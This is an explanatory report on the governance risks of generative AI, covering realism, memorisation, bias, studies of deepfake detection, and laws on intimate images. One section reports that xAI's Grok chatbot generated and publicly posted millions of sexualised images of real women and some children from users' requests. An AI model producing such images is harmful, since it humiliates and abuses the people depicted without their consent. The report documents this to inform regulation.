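# Governance risks of generative AI: realistic synthetic content, memorised data and amplified bias

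## What is different about software that generates content?

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. It uses a generative model, which is a program fitted to a very large collection of existing material that makes new material by sampling from the patterns in that collection. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on generative models, as do image generators and coding assistants.

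Three properties of generative AI models create problems for governance. Their output can pass for human work or a camera recording. They can reproduce sensitive material from their training data. They also repeat, and sometimes strengthen, the social biases in that data. Governance here means laws, technical standards, companies' controls on their own products, and the enforcement of all three.

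### How the models produce text, images and code

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text. The drawing is called sampling, and the text that the user supplies at the outset is the prompt.

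Suppose the text so far is "My sister works as a", and only "nurse", "teacher" and "pilot" could come next, with scores of 3, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 71, 26 and 3.5 per cent. At 0.5 they are about 88, 12 and 0.2 per cent, and at 2 they are about 55, 33 and 12 per cent. A low temperature makes the output more predictable, but it also almost eliminates "pilot", which matters for bias. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce different answers when it is repeated.

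The scores come from a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are the model's weights, and a large model has billions of them. Pretraining sets their values. The developer feeds the network an enormous body of text, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The algorithm minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as example conversations or answers that human raters preferred. It turns a text predictor into an assistant, and developers also use it to suppress output they do not want.

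Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can filter inputs and outputs and withdraw a version that causes problems. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download the "open-weight" model, run it without the developer's filters and fine-tune it for another purpose.

Many image generators use a different procedure, diffusion. During training the developer takes a captioned picture x_0 and mixes it with random noise ε:

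x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

As the step number t rises, a_t falls from nearly 1 (a clean picture) towards 0 (pure static). The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and the noise the developer added. To generate a picture, the software reverses the process, starting from pure static with no photograph underneath and using the user's prompt in place of the caption. The network estimates the noise, the software removes part of it, and the cycle repeats, often for tens of steps, until a clean picture remains. Many audio and video generators use versions of the same method, while some image generators predict a picture token by token, as a language model does.

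A code model is a language model trained on source code, the form of a program that people read and write. It predicts the next token of a program the same way it predicts the next word of a sentence. Developers often fine-tune it by running its programs against automatic tests and rewarding it when they pass. Pretraining has no such check and rewards the model for matching existing code, even when that code is flawed.

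### Why realism, memorisation and bias share a cause

The Generative AI Profile in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) describes generative models as producing "outputs that approximate the statistical distribution of their training data". Realistic synthetic content, memorised data and amplified bias all follow from this.

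Take a phrase that occurs many times in the training text, and let q be the share of cases in which a certain token follows it. If the model gives that token the probability p, its average loss on the phrase is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and this is lowest when p equals q. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. The closer they get, the more its samples resemble real text. If the match were perfect, no statistical test could tell one from the other. So realism is what the training procedure aims at, and a developer who improves the model by this measure also makes its output harder to recognise.

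Some phrases occur only once in the training data, such as a line with a particular person's name and street. Such a phrase has only one continuation in the data, perhaps a telephone number, so q is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the model approaches certainty about that exact continuation. Through this process, called memorisation, the weights come to encode specific training material, beyond what general predictability explains. Memorisation is limited because a model has too few weights to hold all its training text word for word, and because training may pass over a document only once. The model therefore retains little or nothing of most lines that appear once, but much more of a passage that recurs on hundreds of web pages.

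A model learns bias the same way it learns other patterns in its training text. If sentences about nurses continue with "she" nine times in ten, the best-fitting probability is 0.9, whether that figure reflects who works as a nurse or only how people write about nurses. The training loss does not measure whether a pattern is accurate, fair or out of date.

Diffusion models behave similarly. The estimate with the smallest squared error is an average of the training pictures that could lie behind the static, weighted by how likely each one is. A picture that appears many times can dominate the average, and the steps then lead back to it. If most of the pictures captioned "chief executive" show men, most pictures generated from that prompt will too. NIST reports that text-to-image models underrepresented women, racial minorities or both, as well as people with disabilities, when users asked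 for chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges.

Fine-tuning can move a model some way from its training data, and later remedies depend on this. But a developer cannot simply switch off the process that causes memorisation and bias, because the same training that stores a private telephone number also stores the date of the French Revolution, and the model learns prejudiced patterns together with grammatical ones.

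### Comparison with a credit-scoring model

Banks have used statistical models for decades, and regulators were familiar with models like the credit-scoring classifier. It takes a fixed list of facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and payment history, and returns a probability of default. The bank refuses applicants whose probability is above a cut-off. Before the bank uses the model, a tester can run ten thousand past applications through it and compare approval rates for men and women, or count how often it refused people who would have repaid. The test can still miss a group that is rare in the sample, but the tester knows what the possible outputs are and what counts as a wrong one.

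A chatbot with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible answers of just 100 tokens, and most of them neither approve nor refuse anything. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) argues that this makes discrimination law hard to apply, because generated text often does not map directly onto a decision about who gets a loan or a job, as a classifier's output often does. The paper adds that testers cannot easily recreate long conversations, that small changes in a testing procedure give very different results, and that users can alter a model after release, for instance by changing its sampling settings.

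According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate fairness, the same model can receive opposite fairness verdicts under different test protocols. It argues that unfairness persists more because of weak evaluation than a shortage of remedies, since nobody can tell whether a remedy worked or only suited the chosen prompts. It also counts refusals as a fairness issue. A chatbot that refuses some people's questions more often than others' denies them a service, and a test that scores only completed answers would miss this.

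US bank regulators also treat generative models separately. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaced 2011 rules on how banks should check their models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and co-issued the guidance, said it excludes generative models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

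Later in the year the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, mainly for generative models and for agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text. The framework calls the technology "Super Intelligence", a term that Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, traces to an executive order of 29 September 2026. The order told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", while legal definitions stayed the same for now. Under the framework, the strength of the controls can depend on how much harm a failure would do. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Testing remains one of the sixteen components, but the framework also relies heavily on limiting the permitted purpose, human review and monitoring in use. That seems sensible, because nobody can list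 all of such a system's outputs beforehand.

### The main rules and the NIST Profile

Two European laws and one American guidance document come up often in this subject. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties according to how risky a use is, and adds rules for general-purpose models and for disclosing some synthetic content. It applies to providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and to deployers, who use it in their own activities. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs information relating to an identified or identifiable person, known as personal data, whether it is in a customer file or a training set.

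The voluntary NIST Profile of July 2024 lists twelve risks "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI. Five of them cover the three problems, though the grouping below is not NIST's own. "Deepfake", in the first row, means synthetic content that falsely appears to show a real person, place or event.

| Problem | Risks in the Profile | What NIST includes |
|---|---|---|
| Output that passes for real | Information Integrity; Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Disinformation at scale, realistic deepfakes, sexual images of people who did not consent |
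| Reproduced training data | Data Privacy; Intellectual Property | Leaked personal information, copies of protected works, exposed trade secrets |
| Social bias | Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Stereotyped output, worse performance for some groups and languages, overly uniform output |

The other seven are weapons information, confabulation (confident false statements), dangerous or hateful content, environmental impact, poor interaction between people and systems, information security, and opaque supply chains. NIST suggests that all twelve could be sorted into malfunctions, misuse by people and effects on society. Both realism risks fall under misuse and bias falls under malfunction, while data privacy appears in all three groups. The grouping matters in practice because developers are responsible for repairing malfunctions, while rules against misuse have to reach the people who use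 a model.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm summary, counts over 400 suggested actions in the Profile. It also says a company might follow the Profile, which is voluntary, because doing so may serve as a defence if someone later sues it for negligence or bias.

The Profile's standing is uncertain. President Biden commissioned it in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the parent framework, FedScoop reported. By mid-2026 NIST had announced on its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page that the parent framework "is being revised", but the page still listed the Profile. The Action Plan's instruction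 concerns the parent framework, but if NIST also applied it to the Profile, the entries on information integrity and harmful bias would be the obvious ones to change.

### Are these risks new?

A sceptic can say that these risks predate generative AI. Retouchers were removing disgraced officials from photographs in the 1930s, and photo-editing software later made the same work possible on an ordinary computer. Search engines have long turned up strangers' addresses. Newspapers, films and stock-photo libraries spread stereotypes of what a chief executive looks like well before any model did.

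Official documents partly support this. Six of the Profile's twelve definitions begin with "eased" or "lowered", which implies that the harms already existed and have become easier to cause. Davis Wright Tremaine likewise attributes many of the risks to lower barriers for people who want to exploit existing weaknesses. The OCC tells examiners not to treat the technology as a separate category of risk, because it adds to or changes the operational, compliance and credit risks that banks already manage.

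Much of the disagreement is about what generative AI should be compared with. NIST notes in a footnote that calling something a harm presumes a scenario that it makes worse, and that people can reasonably disagree about which scenario to use when the harm is a disparity between groups. In NIST's own examples of such disparities, someone ends up worse off than they would with no AI system. A sceptic would compare generative AI with the older tool instead, as researchers sometimes have. For example, studies that NIST cites found that language models gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine gave. Those results are for models from 2024 and earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones, but comparing with the older tool is the right design.

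Realistic generated fakes do the same kind of harm as edited photos. A forged picture deceives in the same way whoever or whatever made it, and laws on fraud and defamation need not depend on its origin. But generated fakes take less skill and money to make. A convincing forgery used to take a trained person hours, and a convincing fake video took a studio, which kept the number of forgers small. Now a forger can write a prompt in a minute. The harm grows with use, so a lower price alone can change what a society has to do about the problem.

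The search-engine comparison is the weakest of the three, though it is partly right. NIST notes that the sensitive information attackers extracted from language models came from the public domain, so a patient searcher might have found it anyway. But a search engine links to the page it found, so the person concerned can ask the site to delete the page and the search company to drop the link. A model's answer may not include a link, and its weights contain no separate entry for each person that an engineer could delete. Models can also correctly infer sensitive facts that appear nowhere in their training data, by combining scattered details, and they can invent false ones in the same confident tone.

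Generative models get their bias partly from biased media, which make up a good part of their training data. But human biases are more varied. Newspapers lean in different directions, and two loan officers seldom share all their prejudices. If many lenders or employers rely on one model, the same applicants can meet the same error everywhere, a danger that NIST lists under the name "algorithmic monocultures". A model's bias is easier to test for, however. A researcher can ask it the same question ten thousand times, changing only the applicant's name, and count the results. Researchers have run the same experiment on human employers with pairs of invented applications, but they can send any one employer only a few before someone notices.

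## Can people or software still tell synthetic content from real?

In most recent experiments, people still do slightly better than chance at telling synthetic content from real, but not well enough to be relied on. They miss about half the fakes made by the newest video generators and doubt about a quarter of the genuine clips. Software does better than people on some material but worse than chance on other material. Published accuracy ranges from well below 50 per cent to above 90 per cent, and much of that variation comes from how researchers set up their tests.

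### How researchers score the answers

In a typical experiment people see or hear items one at a time, about half of them synthetic, and say whether each is real. The percentage of correct answers can mislead. Someone who calls everything real gets every genuine item right and every fake wrong, and so scores 50 per cent without having looked at anything. Researchers therefore use two measures from signal detection theory, which separates what people can perceive from how they tend to answer. Let H be the share of fakes that a person flags, and F the false-positive rate, which is the share of genuine items that the person wrongly flags. Then

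d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The first measure, d′, is sensitivity. It is zero when someone flags fakes and genuine items equally often, whether that is 10 per cent of the time or 90. The second, c, is response bias. With the formula in this form, a positive c means a leaning towards "real" and a negative one a leaning towards "fake".

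### Video

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) built a test from clips of one person talking to a camera, an obvious format for political disinformation. They collected 271 real clips and used seven generators to make 2,420 synthetic counterparts. The generators worked from an AI model's descriptions of the real clips, so the fakes show similar people in similar settings. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound. They identified 52.6 per cent of the DF26 fakes and 76.0 per cent of the real clips. The same volunteers identified 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of the fakes from two other collections, which were made largely by swapping or animating faces.

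The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", is stronger than these results support. Viewers who could not tell the difference would flag fake and real clips equally often. These viewers flagged 24 per cent of the real clips and more than twice that share of the fakes, which gives a d′ (a measure of ability to tell the two apart) of about 0.77. But results varied widely between generators. Viewers caught 76.5 per cent of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, but only 25.2 per cent of those that LTX 2.3, an open-weight model, made from the first frame of a real video. The subtitle is accurate for LTX 2.3, since viewers flagged real clips almost as often.

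Everyday scenes give a similar result. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips on health, environmental and entertainment topics, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5 per cent of the time, with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.66 and almost no bias towards answering "real" or "AI-generated". Their confidence averaged 64 per cent, close to their accuracy, but overconfident participants were more willing to share the videos.

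How often reviewers recognised synthetic footage of wars and disasters again depended heavily on the generator. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had nine generators continue real crisis videos from the first frame. Reviewers recognised 68.6 per cent of the clips from open-source generators as synthetic, 52.9 per cent of those from commercial ones, and only 40.7 per cent of those from Seedance 2.0.

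Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, had 87 participants judge 18 real clips and 18 synthetic ones made by different techniques. Participants correctly identified 64 per cent of the real clips. They identified as synthetic 79 per cent of the clips animated from a still image, 49 per cent of those that extended real footage beyond its original frame, and 43 per cent of those made from a text prompt. Each technique came from a different generator, so these results do not establish that animated stills are easy to spot. In DF26, three generators made clips both from text and from a starting image. Viewers found the image-based clips clearly harder to judge than the text-based ones for two generators, and about equally hard for the third.

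### Faces and voices

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested how well the same people could tell AI-generated faces and voices from real ones. They registered their plan in advance, which limits selective analysis. The 172 participants, aged 18 to 30, saw each face for 2.75 seconds and heard each voice once. They judged 65.5 per cent of the faces and 54.0 per cent of the voices correctly. Both figures are reliably above chance, but the ability to detect synthetic voices was too weak to be of much practical use (d′ = 0.20, where 0 is chance). Skill with faces barely predicted skill with voices, and confidence did not predict accuracy on voices.

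The voices came from *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), in which Lavan, Irvine and colleagues cloned 40 speakers with a commercial tool, using about four minutes of recordings of each. Fifty listeners judged 58 per cent of the clones and 62 per cent of the real voices to be human, a difference that could be due to chance. These listeners seemed unable to tell clones from real voices, while Ivory and colleagues' listeners had some ability to do so. Both studies used the same clones, but Ivory and colleagues' larger sample could detect a weaker effect. Generic synthetic voices, which copy nobody in particular, were much easier to spot, with a d′ of 1.30. Lavan and colleagues ran their tests in October 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current cloning tools.

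*AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell real photographs of 100 celebrities from new pictures made by ChatGPT. The 115 participants were right 52 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and strongly tended to answer "real photo". Familiarity with a celebrity helped them accept real photographs but not reject fakes. A second group saw each picture between two labelled real photographs of the same celebrity. Their accuracy was 58 per cent, and nearly all the improvement came from catching more fakes.

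People who are exceptionally good at recognising real faces also struggle to detect synthetic ones. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, such people, without training, caught 41 per cent of the synthetic faces, against about 30 per cent for ordinary participants. Their d′, a measure of how well they told synthetic faces from real ones, was 0.02, which is about chance. Ordinary participants scored below chance because they judged synthetic faces to be real more often than they did photographs.

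### Text and mixed media

The broadest evidence on text is a systematic review by Ramos (2026), *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, which covers 30 studies of text, images and voices published in 2025 and 2026. Seventeen studies, with 2,285 participants, concluded that people could not reliably beat chance, and six, with 916, concluded that they could. People did worst on text, where only two of the 24 estimates were statistically above 50 per cent. Trainee teachers could not pick out generated school essays, and surgeons identified the authorship of research manuscripts 54 per cent of the time.

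Ramos's count slightly understates how well people detect synthetic content, because it used the number of raters as the sample size, so a very small study could hardly ever count as above chance. In one such study, two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme spotted generated personal statements with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy. The review also relies on one author's search of one database, and the studies were too varied to combine into a single estimate. Still, several of the larger text studies found accuracy close to 50 per cent, which small samples cannot explain.

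Outside the laboratory, people can discuss what they see. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied a Reddit forum where members post pictures and videos and debate whether they are real. The group's overall view was right for 72.3 per cent of the 285 posts where the submitter supplied the answer. It erred towards suspicion, flagging 55 of 166 real posts as AI-generated and missing 24 of 119 synthetic ones, and it became more likely to reject real material over the year. Forum members come looking for fakes, so they are probably more suspicious than the general public.

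### Why the results disagree

Among the large studies, Kim and Kim's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports the highest human accuracy. Its 1,664 participants correctly classified 85.2 per cent of the portraits, half of which were made with ChatGPT or Google's Imagen 3. Kramer and colleagues had also tested ChatGPT portraits of invented people against photographs from the same public collection, and their participants scored 43 per cent.

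Several differences in design could explain the gap. Kramer and colleagues matched the colour, contrast and blur of each synthetic picture to a real photograph, which removed cues that Kim and Kim's pictures may have kept. ChatGPT also used a different image generator in each study. Kim and Kim gave their participants four practice trials with feedback. These participants were unpaid volunteers who found the test online, so many were probably interested in it. Accuracy also varied with age, from about 88 per cent for people in their twenties to 66 per cent for people in their sixties.

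| Material | Study | Fakes recognised | Real items recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented faces | Kramer and colleagues | 20% | 62% | −0.50 |
| Celebrity faces | Kramer and colleagues | 32% | 70% | 0.10 |
| Cloned voices | Lavan and colleagues | 42% | 62% | 0.10 |
| Cloned voices | Ivory and colleagues | 51% | 56% | 0.20 |
| People speaking on video | Shykula and colleagues | 53% | 76% | 0.77 |
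| Invented faces | Ivory and colleagues | 57% | 74% | 0.85 |
| Portraits | Kim and Kim | 85% | 86% | 2.1 |

The d′ values for the video and portrait studies are calculated from the two percentages beside them, while the others are averages over participants. The share of real items that people recognise varies much less than the share of fakes. In most rows, people lean towards answering "real", which raises their score on genuine items and lowers it on fakes. A headline that gives only one of the two percentages is therefore little indication of how well people can tell real from fake.

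Response bias also depends on which other voices people hear. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings to two groups. Listeners who heard them among generic synthetic voices called 81 per cent of them human, but those who heard them among more convincing voice clones called only 62 per cent human.

In nearly all these experiments, researchers tell participants that some items are fake, a warning people don't get in everyday life. Ramos reports a chat experiment in which participants identified their partner correctly 85 per cent of the time when warned that it might be a chatbot, and 52 per cent of the time without a warning. The experiment had only 21 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the direction is plausible. Ivory and colleagues likewise expect people to detect fewer fakes when nothing has made them suspicious. Detection rates are therefore probably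 lower in everyday life than in these experiments.

### Why detection software fails on new generators

A conventional detector is a classifier, like the credit-scoring model described earlier. Its developer trains it on items labelled real or fake, and it learns whatever separates the two sets. Researchers usually measure its performance by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100 per cent, and random guessing gives 50 per cent.

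Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors. The detectors scored between 76 and 94 per cent on a collection of face swaps and animated faces. On DF26, the best scored 70 per cent and six scored between 44 and 57 per cent. One detector scored 13.6 per cent on the clips from Grok Imagine, which means it usually rated the fake clip as less likely to be fake than the real one.

All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of real videos in which software had altered the faces. Such edits leave traces in and around the face. A current generator makes the whole scene, so those traces may be missing, and it leaves others that were not in the training data. The training did not reward detectors for finding a trace common to all synthetic video, if one exists.

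A retraining experiment by Shykula and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained the best detector on clips from a single new generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its score rose from 66.5 to 96.8 on Grok Imagine and from 76.6 to 95.6 on Veo 3.1, though its new training included clips from neither. So the newer videos do contain usable traces, even where people see none. But the score on Kling 3.0 did not improve, and on LTX clips made from a starting image it fell from 86.5 to 67.0. Training on LTX clips instead of HunyuanVideo clips lowered the average score across all the generators. An updated detector may therefore still fail on the next generator.

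In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared software with thousands of students and found the same dependence on familiar material. One detector was right 97 per cent of the time on faces from StyleGAN2, an older generator whose traces researchers know well, while the students were right 49 per cent of the time. Another detector was right 49 per cent of the time on videos from a collection outside its training data, compared with 63 per cent for the students. That detector labelled 86 per cent of the real videos as fake.

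Reposting makes detection even harder, because each platform may resize and recompress the file, blurring the fine traces. When Liang and colleagues simulated reposting, the share of fakes caught by models specially trained to recognise generated video fell from 46.0 to 1.4 per cent.

General-purpose vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, can also be asked whether a photograph is real. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 19 of these models on the portraits from Kim and Kim's experiment. In June 2026 the best models only matched people in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later a new release, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8 per cent, against 88.5 for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 fakes but also wrongly flagged 22.7 per cent of the real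 photographs as fake.

This is an advance, but it has limits. When the researchers changed the four labelled examples that each model saw first, the verdict changed at least once for about a quarter of the images. The models' stated reasons were also poor evidence, because they cited skin that was "too smooth" both when they correctly flagged a fake and when they wrongly flagged a photograph. The portraits had been online since August 2025, and a separate public data release reveals which of them are real, so some models may have seen both the pictures and the answers in training. Results were much weaker on harder material. Liang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini scored about 55 per cent on 633 crisis videos that had fooled all five human reviewers, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

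### What a flag is worth when fakes are rare

Experimenters usually make about half the items fake, but in most places where people watch videos the share is probably far lower. If π is the share of fakes, the share of flags that are correct is

πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

Suppose that 1 video in 100 is fake and that people judge as accurately as the DF26 viewers did. Out of 10,000 videos, they would flag about 53 of the 100 fakes and miss the other 47. They would also flag 24 per cent of the 9,900 real videos, or 2,376, so only about 2 per cent of their 2,429 flags would be correct.

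Viewers who knew that fakes were rare would probably flag fewer videos, but most of their flags would still be wrong. If they kept the same sensitivity but became cautious enough to flag only 1 real video in 100, the signal detection formula implies that they would catch about 6 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 99 real videos, so about 6 per cent of their flags would be right.

The two leading vision-language models would also differ in how often their flags were right if 1 portrait in 100 were fake. In 10,000 pictures, Claude Fable 5 would catch all 100 fakes but wrongly flag about 2,250 photographs, so 4 per cent of its flags would be right. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores imply that it wrongly flagged just one of the 66 real photographs. At that rate, it would catch 87 fakes and wrongly flag about 150 photographs, so 37 per cent of its flags would be right. One error is too few to estimate the rate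 reliably, but false positives clearly matter most when fakes are rare. If 1 item in 100 is fake, a detector that catches 95 per cent of fakes can wrongly flag no more than about 1 real item in 900 for 90 per cent of its flags to be right.

If a law made platforms remove everything a detector flags, they would therefore remove mostly genuine material, unless the detector were far better than those in these tests. Platforms can reasonably send flagged items to human reviewers, provided the reviewers have more evidence than an item's appearance. Flags are more likely to be right where fakes are common. If half the videos in a fraud investigator's queue were fake, 69 per cent of the DF26 viewers' flags would be right. A regulator that relies on detection should ask for the false-positive rate on recent generators and reposted files, because a score on an old test collection predicts little about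 how a detector will perform on current material.

Rules that rely on the public to spot fakes have a weaker basis. Telling people to be careful can change how often they answer "fake" without making them better at telling fake from real, and Ivory and colleagues cite training for synthetic faces that had this effect. If a bank refused to compensate a customer because they hadn't noticed that a voice was cloned, it would be expecting them to do something that listeners could barely do in 2024.

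Giving people something to check against is more promising. In the study by Kramer and colleagues, reference photographs helped participants more than familiarity did. On the Reddit forum, only 4 per cent of comments that gave reasons tried to trace an item to its source, but evidence of this kind appeared about four times as often in the summaries of the group's reasoning. Watermarks (hidden signals that a generator adds) and provenance records (signed details of how a file was made) are meant to supply such evidence from the start.

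## What harm does realistic synthetic content do?

The best-documented harm comes from fake sexual images. Such an image can humiliate the person in it even when every viewer knows that software made it, so better detection would do little for the victim. Fraud and forged evidence, which do depend on deception, cause real losses, but it is hard to say how much of the loss is due to AI. The evidence of harm is weakest for elections, the subject of some of the most prominent early warnings.

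### The Grok images

In late December 2025, the social network X, then owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began letting users edit any picture posted on the site with one click. xAI's chatbot, Grok, also had a public account that took requests. The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and that the account posted the results publicly. Interest jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

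The most widely quoted estimates come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The campaign group drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI classifier labelled 12,995 of them (65 per cent) as photorealistic sexualised images of people. Staff also checked by hand for people who were clearly under 18 and found 101 sexualised images of children. The group applied both shares to the full total, which gave an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

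Sampling error could shift the larger figure by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children rests on just 101 images, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition matters more than sampling error because it included anyone in underwear or swimwear. The group also did not see the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not tell how many people had consented or how many of the originals were already sexualised.

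Other counts support the general scale. Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 of the images with two AI models, checked a selection by hand and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million showed women in a sexualised way. In a separate sample of over 20,000 images, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53 per cent showed people in minimal attire. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

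X limited image generation to paying users around 8 January. By 13 and 14 January the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen below 10 per cent, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), but Grok's own app and website still produced far more explicit pictures than its account on X. About a week after the first limit, X said that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted that the restrictions relied on blocking by country and reportedly left out the Grok assistant inside X. In June, *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported new research in which users could still get deepfake nudes from Grok.

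Researchers know less about what such images do to the people in them. Lazard, Capdevila and colleagues reviewed 64 articles from psychology and the social sciences in *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* (2025). The articles linked sexual deepfakes to anxiety, depression, damaged reputations and strained relationships, and found that the targets are disproportionately women. But the review found little research on victims' own experience, and inconsistent definitions make it hard to say how common the abuse is. In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026).

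### Why X's risk reports left Grok out

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, both every year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual reports X had published mentioned Grok. Vergnolle gives no explanation from X, but identifies a weakness in the system, which is that the platform writes its own assessment and in practice decides which services to include.

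Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it even if X argues that Grok is a separate product. Including Grok in the reports might not have been enough, because one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item", and their discussion of protecting minors mostly concerned age checks and access to the platform.

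The European Commission opened a case against X on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risks before releasing Grok's image features in Europe, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026). The Commission had not reached a decision by early December.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its own case under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. In the latest update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), dated 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X had fixed faults in its age checks for pornography. Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding and promised another update before the end of the year. The case was still open at the start of December. X could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

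Data protection authorities are also investigating the same images. Ireland's regulator is examining whether X had a lawful basis under the GDPR for processing people's photographs, and whether it built in safeguards and assessed the impact beforehand. The UK's Information Commissioner has a similar inquiry into X and xAI. Data protection law has the advantage of covering the making of an image as well as its spread. In July the MP Jess Asato, one of the victims, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

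### Laws on intimate images

Lawmakers have aimed at different points in the life of an image: making it, sharing it, hosting it and supplying the tool.

| Law | Applies from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| UK sharing offence | 31 January 2024 | Nobody may share, or threaten to share, an intimate image without consent, whether real or synthetic |
| UK Online Safety Act | 17 March 2025 | Platforms must limit the spread of illegal content and take it down swiftly once they know of it |
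| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | 19 May 2025 for individuals, 19 May 2026 for platforms | Nobody may knowingly publish such an image without consent; platforms must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request |
| UK creation offence | 6 February 2026 | Nobody may create such an image without consent or ask for one |
| EU AI Act ban | 2 December 2026 | Nobody may supply or use an AI system to make such images, or child sexual abuse material |
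| EU directive on violence against women | 14 June 2027, the deadline for national laws | Member states must criminalise making and publishing manipulated sexual images where serious harm is likely |

The EU ban applies furthest up the supply chain. A provider may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). That could cover a general image generator as well as an app sold for undressing people. Consent must be explicit and informed, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*).

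The ban covers realistic depictions of a person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. The US act has a similar limit, so many of the bikini pictures in the Grok estimates would probably fall outside both laws, at least where they show adults. The UK definition of an intimate image is wider and includes people in underwear or see-through clothing.

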